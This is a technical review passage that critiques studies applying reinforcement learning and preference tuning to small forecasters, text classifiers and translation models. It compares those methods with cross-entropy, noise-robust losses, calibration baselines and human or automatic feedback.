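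TimeRFT might also make the model overconfident. The expected reward is highest when every sample is the single best forecast, so training tends to narrow the distribution. The KL penalty could limit this, but its coefficient is very small (0.001). If the distribution is too narrow, a shop that orders the 80% quantile of demand would usually order too little. The results tables report only MSE and MAE (mean absolute error), which don't measure whether the forecast intervals contain the outcome as often as they should.

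### Forecasting stock returns

*Fine-tuning Timeseries Predictors Using Reinforcement Learning* starts with a transformer that forecasts stock returns after adjusting for market-wide effects. The paper doesn't give its size. The data run from 2005 to 2024 and include prices, trading volumes and sustainability ratings. The reward is

$$2\exp(-\mathrm{MSE}) - 1$$

It lies between −1 and 1, and its derivative pushes the forecast in the same direction as ordinary squared error, but large errors count for less. At an MSE of 3, the push is about 10% as strong as with squared error alone. A developer who wanted this effect could train on the formula directly.

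The paper argues that supervised fine-tuning becomes unsustainable as the cost of labelling data rises. But computing this reward also requires the actual returns, which are the labels that supervised training would use.

The study compared GRPO, PPO and a multi-agent version of PPO, in which several subagents make forecasts and another agent combines them. The table shows the MSE when half of the forecaster's encoder layers stayed frozen.

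| Method | Financial companies | Industrial companies | Technology companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.202 | 0.120 | 0.124 |
| GRPO | 0.195 | 0.118 | 0.124 |
| PPO | 0.202 | 0.119 | 0.124 |
| Multi-agent PPO | 0.237 | 0.257 | 0.151 |

GRPO reduced the error by 3.5% for financial companies and 1.7% for industrial ones. The paper attributes PPO's weaker results to its critic, a new network much simpler than the forecaster. A critic is also of little use in this task, because it estimates later consequences and a forecast has none. The next input contains the actual returns regardless of what the model forecast. A simulated robot's actions do affect what happens next, and PPO did better than GRPO on two of the three robots.

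These gains are small compared with the differences between the paper's baselines. For industrial companies, the paper compares PPO's error of 0.119 with a baseline of 0.128 in one table and 0.120 in another, so the improvement is either 7% or less than 1%.

Tuning a model on a different sector from the one it was trained on produced larger gains. For a model trained on financial companies, GRPO reduced the error on technology companies from 0.256 to 0.189. But the tuning also gave this model its first data on technology companies, and the study didn't include supervised training on the same data, so the results don't show whether reinforcement learning contributed anything. GRPO also didn't always improve both measures of error. When a model trained on industrial companies was tuned on financial ones, MSE fell from 0.207 to 0.155 but MAE rose from 0.113 to 0.167.

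### Errors that accumulate

*LangTime* addresses the errors that build up when a forecaster uses its own predictions as input. Its forecaster, built on a language model with half a billion parameters, predicts 96 steps at a time and makes longer forecasts by adding its predictions to the input and predicting again. Suppose a quantity starts at 100 and shrinks by 10% a step, but a model that predicts one step at a time has learned a rate of 5%. Its forecast is 5 units too high after one step and 23 units too high after eight. Ordinary supervised training can miss this problem because it uses actual past values, so the inputs never contain the model's own mistakes.

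TimePPO, the paper's version of PPO, has the model generate a long forecast and uses later rewards when updating earlier blocks. The reward combines the reciprocals of three error measures, so it rises as the errors fall, and a tanh function keeps this part of the reward below 1. TimePPO estimates future rewards by assuming that the model will repeat its last output until the end, rather than by training a critic. The loss also includes squared error against the actual values.

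That squared-error term may be doing most of the work. TimePPO calculates its policy ratio from the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the values in a forecast. The printed formula simplifies to

$$\frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{old}}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{new}}}\exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_{\mathrm{new}}-\mu_{\mathrm{old}})^2}{2\sigma_{\mathrm{old}}^2}\right)$$

Reversing a forecast in time would leave this ratio unchanged, because the forecast's mean and standard deviation would stay the same. At the start of an update, when the old and new forecasts are equal, a small change can raise the ratio only by making the forecast flatter. If the code follows this formula, the model can learn which hours should be higher than others only from the squared-error part of the loss, not from the PPO part.

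TimePPO's MSE was about 2% lower than SFT's, averaged over seven datasets. If TimePPO reduces accumulated error, it should help only when the model reuses its own forecasts. Averaging the paper's results by forecast length gives some support for this.

| Forecast length | Blocks needed | TimePPO's MSE compared with SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 96 steps | 1 | 1.2% higher |
| 192 steps | 2 | 3.1% lower |
| 336 steps | 4 | 2.4% lower |
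| 720 steps | 8 | 2.0% lower |

TimePPO was slightly worse when the model made only one prediction and better when it made several. But the advantage didn't grow with the number of blocks, though it might have if accumulated error were the whole explanation.

The paper also doesn't test an obvious alternative to SFT. Because the forecasts are numbers, a developer could have the model generate all eight blocks and directly minimize the squared error of the whole sequence. Nor does the paper report whether SFT and TimePPO had the same number of training steps. The baseline varies, as it does in the study of stock returns. The untuned model's MSE on weather data is 0.259 in the main comparison but 0.267 in the test of the reward's components, where TimePPO reduces it to 0.259.

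### Reasoning before forecasting

Reinforcement learning has a clearer purpose when a model writes text before its forecast, because the forecast's error can't be differentiated through the choice of words. In *Time Series Forecasting via Reasoning*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to reason about a series before writing out the forecast. Their main model, Time-R1, has 7 billion parameters, well above the limit for a small model, but they also tried a 1.5-billion-parameter version. The reward covers accuracy, trend, seasonality, correct formatting and how many peaks and troughs the forecast gets right. On one set of data from electrical transformers, the full method had an MSE of 5.9, compared with 13.2 without reinforcement learning. This comparison greatly favours reinforcement learning, because the supervised stage was only a warm-up with one pass through 3,000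 synthetic examples. The reasoning itself contributed much less, as a version rewarded for giving forecasts without reasoning had an MSE of 6.1. TimeMixer, a conventional forecaster, had an MSE of 6.0.

### Alternatives to reinforcement learning

Xie and colleagues group methods for adapting time-series foundation models by which part of the forecasting process each method changes. One family changes the model's parameters, and another adds information to its input, such as similar series retrieved from past data. The other families combine several models, correct the output or its uncertainty, or make the model smaller or more specialized. There is no separate family for reinforcement learning or preference tuning, so TimeRFT would belong with ordinary fine-tuning, which also changes the parameters but uses a different objective.

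This grouping helps in deciding what to try first. A forecaster that lacks the promotion calendar needs it added to the input, and one with a consistent bias needs its output corrected. None of the four reinforcement learning studies compares its method with retrieval or output correction, so they don't show whether a simpler change would have produced the same gains.

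## Preference tuning of classifiers

A classifier gives a probability to every class on a short, fixed list, so PPO or DPO can train it without the added probability distribution that a forecaster returning a single number needs. Because these probabilities cover a short list, one can also calculate exactly what a reward adds to ordinary training on labels.

### A decision with one step

A classifier makes one choice per input, and that choice does not affect the next input. If a developer can score every class, the expected reward is a short sum, $\sum_k p_k r_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$ and $r_k$ is its reward.

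Suppose a sentiment classifier gives a review probabilities of 50% for neutral, 40% for positive and 10% for negative, and the rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The expected reward is 1.3. Each class has a logit, the raw score that a softmax turns into a probability. The exact gradient of the expected reward for each logit is the class's probability times the difference between its reward and the expected reward. That gives −0.15 for neutral, 0.28 for positive and −0.13 for negative. REINFORCE would estimate these three numbers by drawing classes at random, and would draw "negative" only one time in ten. PPO would also train a critic to predict the expected reward, which the developer can calculate directly.

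The developer can even skip the updates and use the formula for the optimum under the KL penalty to calculate where they would end. With $\beta = 1$:

| Class | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × exp(reward) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.31 |
| Positive | 0.4 | 2 | 2.956 | 0.67 |
| Negative | 0.1 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.02 |

The classifier now picks positive instead of neutral, and nobody had to draw a sample.

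Sampling is still useful when the developer can't score every class. The lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) describes a classifier whose only feedback comes from a black box that takes one class and returns its reward. A shop gets this kind of feedback when it learns how well a product sold with one description, but not with the others. By contrast, *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats cost-sensitive classification, where the data give the cost of every possible choice, as the simplest decision problem.

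A classifier may not need any tuning if we already know how bad each kind of error is. If missing a tumour is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor should follow up whenever the probability of a tumour is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, a doctor who weighs the errors differently can use the same classifier with a different threshold.

### Two classifiers in one

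A reward model that scores every class is a classifier, and the rewards in the example correspond to probabilities of 24%, 67% and 9%. Multiplying these by the reference probabilities and rescaling gives the same 31%, 67% and 2% as before. With $\beta = 1$, the target of preference tuning is therefore the rescaled product of two classifiers, the SFT model and the reward model. Other values of $\beta$ first raise the reward model's probabilities to the power $1/\beta$. A developer who has both networks can multiply their outputs directly, so they need a tuned policy only to get the same result from one network.

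If both networks give 70% to the same class in a two-class task, multiplying their probabilities and renormalizing gives it 84%. That may be about right if the networks rely on different evidence, but if one merely repeats the other, the class is still right only 70% of the time, so 84% is too high.

A computed reward of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest raises the log-odds of the correct class by $1/\beta$, whatever the input. With $\beta = 1$, a correct class with a probability of 10% rises to 23%, so the classifier may still get the example wrong. Raising a correct class from 1% to above 50% requires a $\beta$ below 0.22. When the labels are reliable, the penalty mainly keeps the classifier from learning them.

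### Rewarding the correct class

Without the penalty, the expected reward is just the probability of the correct class, $p_y$. Its derivative with respect to the logit $z_k$ is

$$\frac{\partial p_y}{\partial z_k} = p_y\,(\mathbb{1}[k=y] - p_k)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. SFT minimizes cross-entropy, which is $-\log p_y$. Taking the logarithm divides the derivative by $p_y$, which leaves

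$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_k} = \mathbb{1}[k=y] - p_k$$

The two gradients point in the same direction, but the reward gradient is smaller, at $p_y$ times the size of the other. The table shows how strongly each one raises the correct class's logit.

| Probability of the correct class | Cross-entropy | Reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
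| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 |

When the classifier is confident and correct, the methods hardly differ. When it gives the correct class a probability of only 10%, the cross-entropy gradient is ten times as large. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) describes the same relationship by treating cross-entropy as a policy gradient with a reward of $1/p_y$ for the correct answer. At 10%, sampling from the classifier would produce the correct class one time in ten, with a reward of 10 each time.

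Penalizing mistakes doesn't change this. *Reinforcement Based Learning on Classification Task Could Yield Better Generalization* (2020) trained an image classifier with a reward of +1 for the correct class and −1 for any other. The expected reward is then $2p_y - 1$, so the exact gradient is twice the one above. The paper argues that the classifier learns from the specific wrong class it chose, whereas cross-entropy uses only the correct label. But cross-entropy also lowers the score of every wrong class in proportion to that class's probability.

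The weak push on hard examples can make learning very slow. For a two-class example whose logits can move freely, raising the correct class's probability from 1% to 50% takes about 19 times as long with the reward as with cross-entropy, at the same small step size. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that gradient ascent on expected reward can remain on a plateau at least 0.9 below the best possible value. In *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018), a network trained with an equivalent loss on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, reached at most 38.29% accuracy in 2,000 passes through the data, compared with 39.92% after seven passes with cross-entropy.

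Osband (2026) found in *Planning to Learn* that training a classifier with the exact policy gradient of expected accuracy gives lower expected accuracy than training it with cross-entropy. Sampling noise can't explain this, because the exact gradient has none. Osband argues that the exact gradient reflects only the immediate gain in accuracy from an update, not the better starting point that the update creates for later ones.

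Cross-entropy can also measure future errors. If an example's log-odds rose forever by one unit per unit of time, its errors along the way would total exactly $-\log p_y$. Osband's "horizon loss" counts these errors only over the learning that remains. Its push on an example is the rise in probability that the remaining learning could bring. If log-odds can still rise by 5, an example at 10% gets a push of 0.84 and one at 50% gets 0.49. If they can rise by only 1, the pushes are 0.13 and 0.23, so training now favours the example at 50%, whose probability can still rise more. On handwritten digits and on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, this loss improved accuracy over cross-entropy at a constant learning rate.

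A classifier already trained with SFT is less prone to slow learning, because it gives a high probability to the labels of most of its training examples. On these examples, reward training and further SFT have nearly the same effect. They differ on examples whose labels the classifier still gives a very low probability, which reward training almost ignores. Some of these are hard examples the classifier should learn, and others are mislabeled.

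### Tolerance of wrong labels

Researchers studied this trade-off under another name before RLHF became popular. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, looked for losses that still lead to a good classifier when some training labels are wrong. One candidate was mean absolute error (MAE), which for a classifier compares its probabilities with a label coded as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. The correct class contributes $1 - p_y$ to the error, and the other classes contribute another $1 - p_y$ between them:

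$$\text{MAE} = 2 - 2p_y$$

Minimizing MAE is therefore the same as maximizing the expected reward, and what Ghosh and colleagues prove about one also holds for the other.

Their proof depends on the fact that the rewards for all possible labels add up to a constant, because the probabilities sum to one. Suppose a fraction $\eta$ of the labels is wrong, spread evenly over the other $K-1$ classes. The expected reward under these labels is

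$$(1-\eta)\,p_y + \frac{\eta}{K-1}(1-p_y) = \frac{\eta}{K-1} + \left(1-\frac{\eta K}{K-1}\right)p_y$$

This is linear in $p_y$. As long as $\eta$ is below $(K-1)/K$, the slope is positive, and the classifier that maximizes the reward on noisy labels also maximizes it on clean ones. With ten classes and 60% of labels wrong, the slope is one third, so the noise makes the signal three times weaker but doesn't change which classifier is best.

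Ghosh and colleagues tested this by randomly changing training labels and measuring accuracy on clean test data. The table gives averages over six runs.

| Dataset | Cross-entropy, clean → 60% noise | MAE, clean → 60% noise |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.4% → 58.9% | 99.2% → 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 78.1% → 30.8% | 78.1% → 53.3% |
| RCV1 (news articles) | 91.3% → 79.1% | 87.3% → 86.4% |
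| 20 Newsgroups (forum posts) | 80.1% → 64.4% | 78.9% → 73.2% |

MAE lost much less accuracy on every dataset, though it started 4 points behind on clean news articles. Ghosh and colleagues also acknowledge that training with MAE is slow.

Cross-entropy training loses accuracy on noisy labels because the data is limited and a large network can memorize the individual wrong labels. Its ideal solution would still pick the correct class. With ten classes and 60% uniform noise, that solution gives 40% to the correct class and 6.7% to each of the others. Reward training resists memorization once the network has learned enough to give a wrong label a low probability, because the gradient towards that label is then tiny.

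Zhang and Sabuncu say MAE tolerates noisy labels because it treats every example equally, which is true of the gradient with respect to $p_y$. But *IMAE for Noise-Robust Learning* (2019) points out that MAE gives the most weight to uncertain examples, with probabilities near 50%. The earlier table shows the same pattern in the logits, where the push is 0.25 at 50% and much smaller near 0% and 100%.

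Zhang and Sabuncu also proposed a compromise, generalized cross-entropy:

$$L_q = \frac{1-p_y^{\,q}}{q}$$

The gradient of generalized cross-entropy is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p_y^{\,q}$. A $q$ of 1 gives reward training, and a $q$ close to 0 gives nearly the same loss as cross-entropy. When the model assigns 10% probability to an example's label, the gradient on that label's logit has a size of 0.18 with a $q$ of 0.7, compared with 0.09 for reward training and 0.90 for cross-entropy. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) found that generalized cross-entropy and another robust loss improved quickly early in training, but in several noisy settings their accuracy later levelled off or fell because the network still overfitted the wrong labels.

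Human mistakes are rarely spread evenly across classes. A rater is more likely to confuse "positive" with "very positive" than with "very negative". Ghosh and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for noise that depends on the class. It holds when the correct label remains the most common one for each class and a perfect classifier is possible on clean data. Many judgement tasks don't meet the second condition. In their experiments with this kind of noise, MAE still reached 97.1% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 57.8% for cross-entropy. Developers who know how often raters confuse each pair of classes can correct for the errors directly.

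Reward training helps a classifier disregard a few wrong labels, but it worsens calibration, the match between the classifier's stated confidence and how often it is right. When raters split 70% to 30% between positive and neutral, cross-entropy is lowest if the classifier gives the same proportions. Expected reward is $0.7p + 0.3(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier gives to positive, so it is highest when the classifier puts 100% on positive. The classifier therefore learns to disregard genuine minority opinions as well as wrong labels.

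### ClaHF's rankings

*ClaHF* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the full sequence of SFT, reward model and PPO to text classification. A program builds the preference data from existing labels, so nobody compares outputs, although the name refers to human feedback.

For each training text, the program ranks all the classes by their distance from the correct one. If a film review's label is "positive", the ranking is positive, very positive, neutral, negative, very negative. Every review with the same label gets the same ranking, so the rankings add only a fixed order of classes for each label and no information about individual reviews. That order is partly arbitrary, because "very positive" and "neutral" are both one step from "positive". Ranking by distance is harder to apply to news topics, where it isn't clear whether sport is closer to business or to world affairs.

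The reward model reads a text together with a candidate label written out in words, such as "the sentence is positive", and returns a score. Its loss has two Bradley-Terry terms. The first, with a weight of 0.8, trains the model to score the correct label above every wrong one, and the second trains it to rank the wrong labels. PPO then samples a class from the policy, gets its score from the reward model, subtracts a KL penalty and updates the policy. These tasks have between two and six classes, so Xu and colleagues could have scored every class and used the exact gradient.

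They tested the method with five language models on text and four on code, using five random seeds for each. They measured accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE). ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when predictions are grouped by confidence. The table shows the average change from SFT, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Classes | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
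| AG News (news topics) | 4 | +0.25 | −1.96 |
| SST-5 (film reviews) | 5 | +1.54 | −1.78 |
| Emotion (tweets) | 6 | +0.61 | −0.94 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 2 | +0.68 | −1.70 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 2 | +0.92 | −1.21 |
| Devign (vulnerable code) | 2 | +0.85 | −3.33 |
| BigCloneBench (equivalent code) | 2 | +0.40 | −1.20 |

On the eighth dataset, CoLA, where the task is to judge whether sentences are grammatical, a correlation measure rose by 1.24 points and calibration error fell by 1.92. The improvements are consistent but small. The largest gain in accuracy, on SST-5, is about 34 more correct classifications out of 2,210 test reviews, and the gain on AG News is about 19 out of 7,600 articles.

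### Where ClaHF's gain could come from

The largest gain was on SST-5, whose classes have a natural order. This fits the idea that the rankings help, but the rankings can't explain the gains on the five two-class datasets, where they only record which label is correct. The reward model's loss is then $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{correct}} - r_{\text{wrong}})$, which is the cross-entropy of a classifier with those two scores as its logits. In these tasks the reward model is a second classifier that learns from the same labels with the same loss, and differs mainly in reading the candidate label as text.

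An ablation on the Emotion dataset, with the language model Qwen3, points in the same direction.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 92.57% | 6.75% |
| ClaHF, all pairs weighted equally | 92.78% | 6.44% |
| ClaHF, correct label against the rest | 93.15% | 5.98% |
| ClaHF, both parts of the loss | 93.62% | 5.06% |
| ClaHF, both parts, critic's loss removed | 93.20% | 5.67% |

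Training on only the comparisons between the correct label and the rest produced more than half of the accuracy gain, and those comparisons contain the same information as the original labels. Treating all pairs equally produced little gain, and removing the critic's loss as well resulted in 92.53% accuracy, no better than SFT. Xu and colleagues conclude that the critic stabilizes training by reducing noise in the rewards. An exact gradient would have removed the noise from sampling classes. The researchers seem to have compared settings on the test set, because the full method's figures in the ablation are identical to its test results. This could make the chosen setting look slightly better than it is.

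If the reward model is a second classifier, the most important missing comparison is with an ensemble of SFT classifiers. Xu and colleagues compare ClaHF only with SFT because they consider no existing RLHF method for classification mature. They trained each model with five random seeds, so they could have averaged the probabilities of two or more SFT classifiers without further training. They also don't report the reward model's own accuracy as a classifier, so readers can't tell whether PPO improved on the reward model or only copied it into another network.

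Combining two classifiers might also explain the better calibration, which is otherwise surprising for a method that maximizes a reward. Suppose the SFT model assigns a class a probability of 90% and the reward model assigns it 30%. Their normalized product is 79%, so confidence falls on an input where a mistake is more likely. When both assign 90%, the normalized product rises to 99%. Whether calibration improves overall depends on how often the networks disagree and how often they are wrong when they agree.

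Other missing baselines are cheaper than an ensemble:

- Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, which a developer chooses on validation data. If a two-class model says 95% when it is right 88% of the time, dividing by 1.5 corrects the figure. The predicted class never changes, so this could match ClaHF's calibration gain but not its accuracy gain.
- Label smoothing trains on softened targets, such as 90% for the correct class with the other 10% shared among the rest. Xu and colleagues discuss it in their review of earlier work but don't test it.
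- An ordinal loss charges more for a distant mistake than for a near one. On SST-5 it would give the model the order of the classes directly, without a reward model.

A fair test would also continue SFT for as many updates as PPO received, at the same low learning rate.

### Comparing inputs instead of outputs

*Prefer to Classify* (Kim, Shin and Kang, 2023) collected preferences from crowd workers, who saw two sentences with the same label and were asked which was more positive, more neutral or more negative. Because the workers compared inputs instead of outputs, their choices add information about degree that the labels lack.

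Kim and colleagues collected 5,000 comparisons of sentences from DynaSent-R2, a sentiment dataset. Two workers judged each pair, and a third broke ties. If the workers still disagreed, the pair was marked as having no preference. The first 1,000 pairs were random. For the other 4,000, the researchers trained a model on the comparisons collected so far and picked the pairs on which its parts disagreed most.

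The classifier, a version of the language model RoBERTa, learned the ordinary labels and the comparisons at the same time, without reinforcement learning. Three small extra networks used the Bradley-Terry model to predict which sentence the workers preferred, and one loss term was added to make their predictions differ. Another term was meant to make the classifier more confident about the preferred sentence. The printed formula for that term has the opposite sign, so the code presumably differs.

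The experiment tested the comparisons against the obvious alternative of labelling more sentences. Every model in the table started with 7,500 labelled sentences. The ranges are standard deviations over five seeds.

| Additional data | Accuracy | Accuracy on hard sentences | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% ± 1.3 | 59.3% | 9.25% |
| 5,000 more labelled sentences | 71.2% ± 1.4 | 57.9% | 9.19% |
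| 5,000 GPT-3 comparisons | 71.5% ± 1.2 | 61.8% | 6.64% |
| 5,000 comparisons from past votes | 71.4% ± 1.2 | 61.2% | 6.75% |
| 5,000 human comparisons | 71.7% ± 1.0 | 62.1% | 6.09% |

Hard sentences are those whose labels annotators disagreed about. The comparisons from past votes require no new annotation, because the dataset already records how five annotators labelled each sentence. If all five labelled one sentence positive and only three labelled another positive, the program marks the first as preferred.

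The four kinds of additional data differ too little in accuracy to be ranked. Human comparisons beat extra labels by 0.57 points, or about four of the 720 test sentences, and beat GPT-3's comparisons by two sentences. The difference in calibration is much clearer, at 6.09% against 9.19%. Extra labels helped most on easy sentences, where they raised accuracy to 84.2%, against 83.0% for human comparisons.

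It is less clear that the content of the comparisons caused the improvement. GPT-3, past votes and crowd workers gave the same answer for only 10.72% of pairs, yet all three sources improved calibration by similar amounts. If each source had picked at random among "first", "second" and "no preference", all three would have agreed on about 11% of pairs. This benchmark is rough because the sources don't use the three answers equally often, but it suggests the sources share very little information. Part of the improvement may come from the extra networks and loss terms, which the model trained on more labels didn't have. Training on randomly shuffled comparisons would show how large that part is.

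When Kim and colleagues trained only on the about 990 pairs for which the three sources gave three different answers, human comparisons did work best and GPT-3's worked worst. But at the paper's rate of 1.60 dollars for ten, 5,000 human comparisons would cost about 800 dollars, compared with 8 dollars for GPT-3's.

Records of past votes can also improve a classifier without comparisons, by serving as soft labels, which give the proportion of annotators who chose each label. On six datasets with such records, average accuracy was 78.1% with ordinary training, 78.7% with soft labels, and 79.6% with the method of Kim and colleagues. Soft labels achieved 0.6 points of the 1.5-point gain by changing only the training targets. Kim and colleagues' method also worked on photographs, raising the average accuracy of a small image classifier that recognized features of a scene, such as natural light,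 from 76.5% to 78.1%.

The study also provides an outside check on ClaHF's baseline. With plain fine-tuning of RoBERTa on the Emotion dataset, Kim and colleagues got a calibration error of 4.0%. Xu and colleagues report 7.2% for the same model and dataset after SFT and 6.8% after ClaHF. Kim and colleagues trained for twice as many passes at half the learning rate. The studies may group predictions differently when they calculate the error, but the gap suggests that ordinary training choices can affect calibration more than ClaHF does. In Kim and colleagues' tests, label smoothing left calibration on Emotion unchanged and made it worse on CoLA, where the error rose from 3.6% to 4.6%.

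### Real human feedback in moderation and medicine

Xu and colleagues describe studies of RLHF for classification as scarce, and leave the use of real human feedback to future work. Content moderation would be a natural place to try it, because people disagree about what they want to see and no later event shows who was right. *Promptimizer* (2025) lets people build personal content filters, but their feedback changes the written instructions to a large language model rather than the weights of a small classifier. One of its design goals is for users to understand their filters, and written instructions are easier to inspect than weights. A single user is also unlikely to provide the thousands of comparisons that the crowd workers did.

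The choice between comparing outputs and comparing inputs matters even more in medicine. A doctor who picks between "benign" and "malignant" for one scan gives the classifier an ordinary label, and a biopsy may later provide a better one. A doctor who says which of two malignant scans is more advanced adds information that neither label contains. To find out whether such comparisons are worth a specialist's time, researchers would need to test them against labelling new scans for the same number of hours, and against grading each scan directly.

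## Evidence from translation, summarization and vision models

No formula fully measures the quality of a translation or summary, so people's ratings can add information. In three experiments from 2018 to 2020, researchers recruited people to rate translations or summaries. Newer studies of small translation models instead use automatic metrics or corrections that translators have already made. For images, researchers have used metrics that compare a model's output with existing human labels.

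### Scoring or comparing translations

*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) tested whether people should score translations or compare them. The study used 400 German sentences from TED talks, each with two English translations of similar length but very different quality. Sixteen university students scored the 800 translations from 1 to 5, and 14 students compared the two translations of each sentence. Some items appeared twice to check whether raters gave consistent answers. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

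| Agreement | Scores from 1 to 5 | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between raters, adjusted for generous and strict raters | 0.28 | – |
| Between the most self-consistent raters | 0.51 (8 raters, adjusted) | 0.39 (5 raters) |
| Between a rater's first and second answers | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Raters were somewhat more consistent with themselves when comparing than when scoring, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) cites this study as showing that comparisons are less reliable than scores, but the unadjusted agreement between raters was almost the same for both methods.

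Kreutzer and colleagues then trained a reward model on each kind of feedback. Because 800 translations are very few for a neural network, they added 90,000 others that a program had scored by overlap with human translations. About four in five training examples came from this larger set. They then used a REINFORCE-style algorithm to tune a translator that had learned from 5.9 million general sentence pairs, aiming to adapt it to TED talks without any human translations of the talks.

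BLEU measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one. The translator's BLEU score rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with the reward model trained on scores and to 27.8 with the one trained on comparisons. Training directly on the 800 rated translations, without a reward model, gave 27.5.

The results were almost the same when a program supplied both kinds of feedback (28.2 for scores and 27.8 for comparisons), so inconsistent raters don't explain why comparisons did worse. Comparisons may have done worse partly because they contained less information. One rater's 800 scores carry up to about 1,860 bits, while 400 comparisons with a "no preference" option carry up to about 630.

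More careful raters would probably not have helped much, since human scores worked nearly as well as the program's. The small amount of feedback was a larger limitation. With unlimited computed rewards, BLEU reached 32.5, and SFT on 153,000 translated sentences from TED talks improved BLEU by up to 7 points. The main results don't include a reward model trained only on the 90,000 program-scored examples, so it isn't clear how much of the 1.1-point gain came from the students.

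More feedback doesn't help if it is unreliable, though. In an earlier e-commerce experiment, users gave 148,000 star ratings to translations of about 70,000 product titles, but training on these ratings failed. The same methods had worked with simulated ratings of similar text, so the researchers blamed the quality of the users' ratings.

### Corrections that translators have already made

Many companies pay translators to correct machine translations before publication. Each correction gives a preference pair, with the corrected version chosen and the machine's version rejected. Berger and colleagues used such pairs for preference tuning and got the best results when they first ran SFT on the corrected versions. *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits* (Berger, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to terms with several valid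 translations, where the right choice depends on context and a company's style guide. For English to German, combining SFT and preference tuning made the translation of terms more accurate without significantly lowering overall quality.

Old corrections may be worse than a new model's output. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Amazon, where researchers had 24,000 corrections to the output of older English-to-Hindi translation systems and wanted to improve a newer model. They selected corrections that made the style more conversational or fixed punctuation, because the new model was still weak there. The table shows the change in the percentage of text segments that passed a language model's quality checks.

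| Training | Passed all seven checks | Passed the accuracy check |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the corrections | +1.8 points | +1.5 |
| DPO | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| StalePO without its token-level penalty | +7.4 | −6.4 |
| StalePO | +14.9 | −5.4 |

DPO can raise the probability of a correction to an older model's translation even when the new model's own translation is better. StalePO tends to lower the probability of both the correction and the old translation, but it lowers the old translation's more. It also penalizes the new model if its original translation becomes less likely, and applies a KL penalty to each token (a word or part of a word). Professional translators reviewed 2,000 segments and found that the share passing all checks rose by 13.8 points, but accuracy fell by 3.5 points.

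The model has 120 billion parameters, so the size of the gain is weak evidence of what small models would gain. But any team that replaces its model and keeps its old feedback can have the same problem. Such a team should first check whether the corrections are better than the new model's own outputs. If they are, SFT on the corrections is a sensible place to start.

### Small translation models without raters

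Recent work on smaller translation models often uses NLLB-200, an open model covering 200 languages, with versions of 600 million and 1.3 billion parameters. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa, 2026) tuned both versions with GRPO. The reward combines LaBSE, which measures whether two sentences in different languages have similar meanings, with COMET-Kiwi, a network that estimates translation quality. Neither needs a human translation of the sentence. However, COMET-Kiwi's developers trained it on earlier human ratings, so it is in effect a ready-made reward model.

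Scores improved for all 13 languages tested. The largest gain, for Traditional Chinese, was 5.03 points on chrF++, which measures overlap with a human translation in characters and words. Gains on chrF++ are better evidence than a higher reward would be, because chrF++ wasn't part of the reward. On languages with complex word forms, the method was competitive with three passes of SFT on human translations. Gains were largest where the original model was weakest and the reward best distinguished good translations from bad ones. The second condition fits Razin and colleagues' finding that a policy learns slowly when its outputs all get similar rewards.

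*Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also tunes the two NLLB models without human translations. It uses 6,000 sentences per language and discards the translations that come with them.

Metrics can also choose pairs for DPO. In *CRPO* (2025), the larger NLLB model generated 64 translations of each sentence, and several selection methods were used to form preference pairs from them. Three existing methods raised the average score on one quality metric from 0.836 to between 0.841 and 0.847, and according to the paper, its own method did better. A form of fine-tuning based on estimated quality lowered the score to 0.820. These scores are all automatic, so they don't show whether readers would notice a difference.

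The training data affects how far gains from reinforcement learning transfer. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) describes a translation system for 1,600 languages. When its developers used reinforcement learning on instructions that followed a few narrow templates, the model improved on similar inputs but generalized poorly. More varied instructions produced gains that carried over to other inputs. Reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning was also difficult because the model's samples varied too little.

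### How a summarizer learned to copy

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tuned a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In their first two tasks, the model continued a passage from a book in either a happy or a vividly descriptive style. Raters chose the best of four continuations, a reward model learned from 5,000 of these choices, and PPO tuned GPT-2 using the reward model. Raters preferred the tuned model to the original 88% of the time for happy text (the paper's introduction says 86%) and 86% of the time for descriptive text. Using 20,000 choices instead of 5,000 made little difference.

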